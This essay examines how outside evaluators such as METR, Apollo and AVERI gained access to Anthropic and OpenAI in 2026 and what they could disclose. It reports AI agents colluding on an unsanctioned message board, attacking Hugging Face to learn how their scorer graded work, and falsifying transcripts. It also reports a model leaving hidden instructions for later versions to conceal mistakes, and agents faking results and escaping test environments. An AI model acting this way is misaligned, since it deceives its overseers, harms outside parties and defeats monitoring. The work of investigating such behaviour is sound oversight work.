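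The follow-ups would have been a problem even if everyone had answered, because Anthropic selected employees whose answers implied more risk. Employees who gave reassuring answers might have misread the question too, and correcting errors in only one direction moves the result in that direction even when every correction is sound. METR also thought employees might be less willing to give an alarming answer in a direct conversation. It saw no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

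The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title included the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the questions in its key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". After running randomised trials of programmers working with AI, METR already doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It considered the sample size a minor weakness, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, 16 unanimous answers would still be consistent with up to about one in six comparable colleagues disagreeing.

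Even a perfect survey would not have been enough either, because it asked about full automation. Models could run all the experiments and analyse all the results while humans still chose the direction of the research. That would not count as full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields, which Anthropic had not given, though METR thought Anthropic was probably right.

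### How public use filled the gap

METR concluded that the risk report was probably right that the risk was very low, but that the evidence in it was inadequate. From the report alone, METR would likely have disagreed. Anthropic's private material helped, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 made, but METR still wanted evidence from outside the company. It had its own tests of the model, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

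If Opus 4.6 had been able to take over the work of researchers, months of wide use would probably have revealed it. Such a model would be useful to thousands of laboratories and companies, and many of them would want to talk about it. The lack of such reports is therefore better evidence than a lack of reported jailbreaks, since an attacker who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet.

Product evidence therefore made up for a weakness in the primary evidence, but it became available only after Anthropic had decided to release Opus 4.6. Such evidence is also unavailable for a model that stays inside the company, where automated research would be most likely to begin. METR's agreement covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models and explicitly excluded Mythos Preview.

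Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and could have vetoed all of it, but it didn't remove anything. A veto normally means that the public sees only the reviews a company is willing to accept. This one was less damaging because Anthropic let METR say throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. METR has said it wants to limit such control to redactions in future, though its next major study of Anthropic showed that a company can withhold a lot through redactions alone.

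### Measuring the speed of research

In May 2026 METR raised the possibility of large acceleration without full automation, and by that summer it had become the main question. METR staff studied it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and received data on benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code production and spending on AI agents. Anthropic declined to provide a few items even to METR, and the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

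METR published its results on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

That judgement draws on a narrower measurement, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025 these scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

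The interval leaves out some uncertainty, because the result also depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. Across METR's alternative choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. On this evidence, progress has very likely sped up, but the factor of two is much less certain.

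METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but called that figure substantially uncertain. With the current rate at twice the old one, the simplest reading is that Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help.

Employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company.

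The 12 and the 2 could both be right, though. Suppose the tasks that AI speeds up twelvefold used to take 55% of a project's time, and waiting for experiments that run no faster than before took the other 45%. The project would then take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of its old time, or about half.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the limits METR acknowledged. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that members of METR's team disagreed with one another.

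### What Anthropic left out in August

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public about this in August. In its risk report that month, Anthropic had kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", although rud.is judged the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

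METR had read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic was less sure that the acceleration was below two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From other figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

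Anthropic's public sentence may still have been literally true. It compared the speed of research with and without AI, while METR's November estimate concerned how fast the models were improving, whatever the cause. Dividing METR's current rate of 2 by the 1.2 that might have remained without AI gives about 1.7, which is less than two. But Anthropic could not reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader who learned only that the number was below two would have missed how close it might be. The sentence about plausibly exceeding two has since become public, and it is hard to see how it could have helped a competitor in August, so Anthropic's usual reason for redactions doesn't explain this omission well.

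In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

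On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement came in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The threshold applies whether a company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic said it had based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore accepted the outcome that METR had called plausible, but did not concede that its July models had met the threshold. Outsiders can't settle that remaining disagreement because much of the relevant evidence is redacted.

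### Trusting the evaluator

Under the terms of the November study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could also publish its broad conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

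This is better than letting a company suppress the verdict, since the public at least learns that an outsider is worried. But readers can't follow the argument, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach a different conclusion. METR conceded that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

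That judgement deserves some weight. METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and the company's public wording in November, so it doesn't seem to have softened its findings to keep its access. METR's team also had not expected to find substantial acceleration, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Evidence that readers can't see was apparently strong enough to change the minds of specialists who could see it.

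METR was more independent in interpreting the data than in gathering it. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with the team and spent substantial time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback. METR thought they were probably the two people at the company who knew most about measuring the acceleration, so their help was valuable. But because METR relied on Anthropic's data, a mistake in the company's internal scores could have carried over into METR's estimate. An evaluator could guard against this by rerunning a sample of the benchmarks on the unreleased models.

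Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day the study appeared, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the company had removed a great deal and that this would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

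His argument is convincing about methods. If Anthropic has found a training technique or a way of organising AI agents that greatly speeds up research, publishing it would help companies that may be less careful speed up too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down, so it would have been odd for the company to then publish ways to speed up. The argument is weaker for measurements. A competitor that learns one team's output has doubled has little to copy unless it also learns how the team did it.

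METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though its understanding had changed several times and it was not confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. This redaction is a more difficult case because a competitor would like to know which obstacles Anthropic has overcome, and lawmakers need much the same information to judge whether progress is about to get even faster. Any public wording that helped lawmakers would also help the competitor.

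McCandlish was open about the commercial motive, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have been dangerous in a competitor's hands and how much was only valuable to Anthropic. It is also unclear whether it was in Anthropic's interest to show rapid progress. The company was about to sell shares, and rapid progress might attract investors but also lead to stricter regulation.

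Anthropic had given a similar reason for withholding evidence when its message was reassuring. It said that human research, not help from AI, explained the jump in capability between its earlier models and Mythos Preview. forecastingaifutures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Such secrecy can shield false reassurances from scrutiny as well as true warnings, and readers can't tell from the redactions whether a claim is true.

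One option is to show the evidence to more people without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then question the company about the bottlenecks, and competitors would learn nothing unless somebody leaked the report. Each additional reader raises that risk, and evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A second evaluator with the same access as METR would probably be safer than a congressional committee, and could say whether it agreed with METR's reading of the evidence.

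### What a reader can still check

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell which conclusions have some public support and which rest on METR's word. The estimate of 1.9 has some public support because Anthropic had published similar figures, of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released.

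Outsiders can run their own benchmarks on the released models, but the results support the claim less strongly. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, anyone will be able to test whether they are as capable as the company's scores implied, but, as with Opus 4.6, only months after the decisions that such tests could have informed.

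METR could also publish a hash of its full report, as Anthropic did for its unreleased Mythos findings. If the redacted passages are no longer sensitive in a year or two and the full report is released, readers could use the hash to confirm that it is the text METR wrote in 2026.

Outsiders can also test the finding about bottlenecks without the redacted pages. If Anthropic's new models improve no faster over the next year than its models did before October 2025, METR probably missed an important obstacle. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, which readers will be able to compare with METR's estimate. Agreement between the two would be limited evidence that they are right, because both would rely on the same internal data.

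## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR could estimate the pace of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic let METR's staff see data on unreleased models and question employees. Outside testing had usually been narrower. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints of its models using their own methods, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but those groups were testing products that were about to go on sale.

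In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models before public release is not enough. A developer may use a model on its own systems for months before outsiders see it. During that time an employee could misuse the model, or the model, with access to the company's code and computers, could act against its instructions. METR wanted developers to monitor internal use better, disclose how they decide whether to train more powerful models, and protect whistleblowers much more strongly. It accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security.

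Tests of a finished model may also miss warning signs that appear during training. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving instructions that told its later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. Only someone with access to the training records could have read those instructions.

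### Six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an example of this kind of risk, because it mainly involved an internal model that the public could not use. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the break-in at OpenAI's offices. They published the results on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

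They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would grade their work, and errors in the test had made some agents' tasks impossible. Hugging Face could see the intrusion in its own systems, but OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning.

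OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, after they pointed out gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. The investigators had assumed that a word in many of the messages referred to a project phase, but on the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

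They also tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, the check could reveal careless selection more easily than deliberate deception.

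The agents might have altered the evidence too. Agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed them. Even when a developer has been honest, an investigator of such an incident can no longer assume that the records are reliable.

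There was far too much material for three people to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and 130,000 hours for all of them, which is 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR said these agents were often unreliable. The investigators did not notice some of the agents' errors for some time, and METR expected that others remained. Sol was also one of the models under investigation and had produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts. A model from another developer could have reread a sample as a check, but OpenAI would have had to let a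 competitor's system process its confidential records.

The main findings are more reliable than the details. The AI readers could easily misjudge why a particular agent joined in, but only an enormous error would lead them to count 700 participants if there were just a handful.

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was worth asking, although the answer could also shift some of the blame away from the model. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, and the later compromise of its infrastructure.

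Under these limits, the investigation fell well short of what METR considers thorough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, which the company said it had deactivated and encrypted, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

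So was the question of whether the incident fit a pattern. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents defied their users, broke out of test environments or faked results. In November, California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

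OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR told readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

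### The terms of the earlier pilots

Before the break-in, METR had tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies as a whole and planned to repeat the exercise periodically, so the timing did not depend on a product launch.

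METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to comments. No company had the right to approve the public report, whereas in some earlier work METR had needed a company's approval for the whole text.

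The companies kept two important protections. A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and no one would announce that it had taken part. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

The right to leave silently could bias the public report. If five companies joined and the one with the worst results left, the report would describe four fairly careful companies, and readers wouldn't know there had been a fifth. METR could have prevented this by announcing the participants at the start, but fewer companies might then have agreed to join. Allowing silent exits was probably reasonable for a first trial, but it would be a poor rule for a permanent system, because the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to leave.

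OpenAI allowed less disclosure in a smaller exercise that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that someone accompanied the researchers on site and that their OpenAI laptops never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

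The researchers had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement, as it had with GPT-5.5 in April.

### What the companies agreed to in the autumn

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

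The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. This fear is understandable, since a group such as METR works with all the leading developers. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR tries to limit the risk with six levels of confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy under which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

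Anthropic told Reuters that it had not asked for control in every discussion, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not want to approve whole reports. On 14 October METR published its own requests, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can still redact their reports. Those in the top tier have similar publishing rights, and their access is close to an employee's.

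METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also working on an arrangement with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and was talking to Hugging Face.

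Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Informal conversations can alert evaluators to problems that they would have to guess at if they could ask only prepared questions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, giving each a defined task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against the company, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

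METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR: the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report. | A defined task for each of the four. METR sets its own priorities within one training run. |
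| Access | METR: similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. | Whatever OpenAI judges each task to need. It can limit Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. | Apollo can talk to pre-approved employees. It must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else. |
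| Choice of personnel | Anthropic chooses the organisations. METR has six people inside. | OpenAI chooses the organisations. Apollo will have six people inside. |
| Publication | The lowest tier needs approval. The middle and top tiers do not. | Apollo will publish two reports. Goodfire will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the content. | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions. |
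| Attestation | No such condition in the terms Reuters reported. | Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. |
| Duration | No end date in the terms Reuters reported. | Apollo: four months. |
| Pay | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses their models free of charge. | The same for METR. |

The attestation rule is the most unusual of these terms. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word alone. It can look for the gap in the logs, if it has access to them, or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

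A rule of this kind is reasonable because employees can be wrong and the public can later hold the company to a formal statement. But the rule also makes it risky for employees to talk. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a fact that only a few people knew, the company can probably work out who disclosed it. An evaluator could reduce that risk by searching the records first and asking for an attestation only if the search fails.

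Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but because OpenAI recently wanted to buy it, a second evaluator should still check any reassuring conclusion it reaches.

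### The September pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, but the November terms fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

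OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems fair, if incomplete. METR can sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read the monitoring records, and it would learn more about that run this way than from months of reading Slack.

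Broad access is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the scope. Anthropic's bioweapons filters, for example, did not cover its contractors. An evaluator with an agreed list of questions would probably not have asked about this, because the company would have helped write the list. An evaluator who could read and talk as freely as an employee might have found it by accident. Anthropic's arrangement with METR allows for this kind of discovery, and OpenAI's with Apollo mostly doesn't.

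OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises it had signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He takes this to mean the company is retreating to the weaker commitment, though he is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. Four months of work by Apollo may persuade OpenAI that it can safely allow more. But Altman's pledge did not mention a first phase, so an outsider who took him at his word in September would have been misled.

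### Three dismissals

Between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post of 8 October in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said the company gave this reason only orally and without details. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

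Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation found the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. Mowshowitz adds that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining a dismissal.

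The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The three dismissed researchers have an interest in a flattering explanation, and OpenAI has an interest in not appearing to punish critics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the first reports did not identify the information or the group that received it. OpenAI had a serious complaint if the researchers passed on material that METR had no agreement to see, but the dismissals were indefensible if they passed on what METR needed for an investigation that OpenAI had invited.

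Outside evaluation suffers whatever the answer, because employees at OpenAI know that three colleagues who worked closely with evaluators lost their jobs, but don't know exactly what the three did wrong. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. It also quotes OpenAI's reply that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

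The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committee and board, asking the company to keep its promise about embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

The Apollo agreement's list of approved employees partly meets the request for written rules. People on the list know they may talk, which gives them some protection. Other employees get a message closer to the one criticized in the letter, because they have to go through the company to reach Apollo if they notice something wrong.

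### Goodwill and what it costs

METR's funding makes it freer than most evaluators to displease a developer. METR says it accepts no donations from, or directed by, employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AISI, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Few other evaluators could fund themselves this way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and asked who would pay for their work.

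Critics have examined METR's social ties as well as its finances. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that some of its staff came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and some of its main funders have links to the effective altruism movement. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has criticised its connections to people and investors around Anthropic. Such ties could make evaluators too sympathetic to developers, although people who have never worked at a frontier developer would find it harder to know what to ask for. METR has also published criticisms of Anthropic, which count against the simplest version of the charge, that it is too sympathetic to criticise the company.

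METR's dependence on access is a bigger problem than its funding. At OpenAI it used about $400,000 in free computing credits, less than 1% of the money it had raised in the previous six months, so it could have paid for them. But it could not have bought the access OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI provided a version of Sol without its cyber filters, which METR called crucial, and raised their usage limit tenfold. OpenAI could have refused either request, or not invited the investigators back after the first two days.

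METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with developers had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR also disclosed that, during the Hugging Face investigation, concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stood by its conclusions in both cases.

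All of these pressures push an evaluator to leave things out, but none would lead METR to invent a problem. Readers can therefore trust its alarming findings more than the absence of such findings. METR had an interest in a good relationship with OpenAI, yet it reported that 700 agents had joined an attack. When METR does not compare two companies, readers can't infer that the companies are equally careful.

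Even so, the reports contain a great deal that the public could not have learned in any other way. Testing released models would not have revealed the message board or the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, so a fully independent evaluator without inside access could not have reported either. A report by an evaluator with inside access is more valuable than a fully candid one by an outsider, even if the first has been softened, provided the evaluator discloses where.

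Six people can cover only part of a company that size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. AI agents can help read them, but the Hugging Face investigation showed how much this makes evaluators depend on unreliable readers. The team's small size would matter less if the team chose what to sample and said what it had not examined.

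Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the inspectors' legal authority. A bank can't choose its inspectors or remove them after a critical report, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and take part voluntarily. In an open letter described in RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, more than 200 researchers asked for independent reviews with broad access and protection for evaluators against reprisals. Developers could offer part of that protection, without revealing trade secrets, by signing contracts that guarantee access for a fixed period regardless of the first report's findings. METR would then have less reason to worry about losing future access while writing its report.

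## AVERI's assurance levels and the double-blind test of a Google model

An evaluator with a few days of access to one model and an evaluator with six people inside the company can both report that they found no serious problem. Readers need to know how much checking such a report is based on. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI is closer to a think tank than to an auditing firm, as he explains in *The Launch of AVERI*, and carries out audits only as pilots.

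Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Some of these organisations would gain from greater demand for audits, though their staff know better than most people what an outsider can check with each kind of access.

### What an audit covers

Auditors in this scheme verify a developer's safety and security claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards, so a developer can't pass just by promising little. However, existing laws contain few such standards.

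The paper puts four kinds of risk in scope:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, from deleting critical files to pursuing goals that nobody gave the model;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that the list covered every serious incident involving a frontier system. That is reassuring about known harms, but the database can't include harms that haven't happened yet. The list excludes slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

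The paper's most useful idea is that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor can be right about one model and still wrong about the developer's overall risk, which the paper calls an abstraction error. The auditor may have tested the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs internally, or the settings may change after the test, as they did with GPT-5.5. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets tools and a long task. The public product may also be well protected while the servers that store the weights are not. Auditors should therefore also look at how the company makes decisions and uses its computing power, since unexplained use could point to an undisclosed model.

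The conditions for independence come mostly from financial auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and their firm should not also sell it consulting. The fee must not depend on the result. People who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on a related audit, and standard contracts should make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it.

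Even a fixed fee leaves an auditor hoping for repeat business. In other industries, a client becomes a concern when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist with six equally large clients would get about 17% from each, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, Brundage has since suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that lets developers pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. The second idea would also stop developers from deciding whom to let in, a problem that METR's refusal of company money does not solve.

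### Four levels of assurance

The paper's scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Its cost estimates are rough, and its dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | One system through its API, in several versions and with filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
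| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
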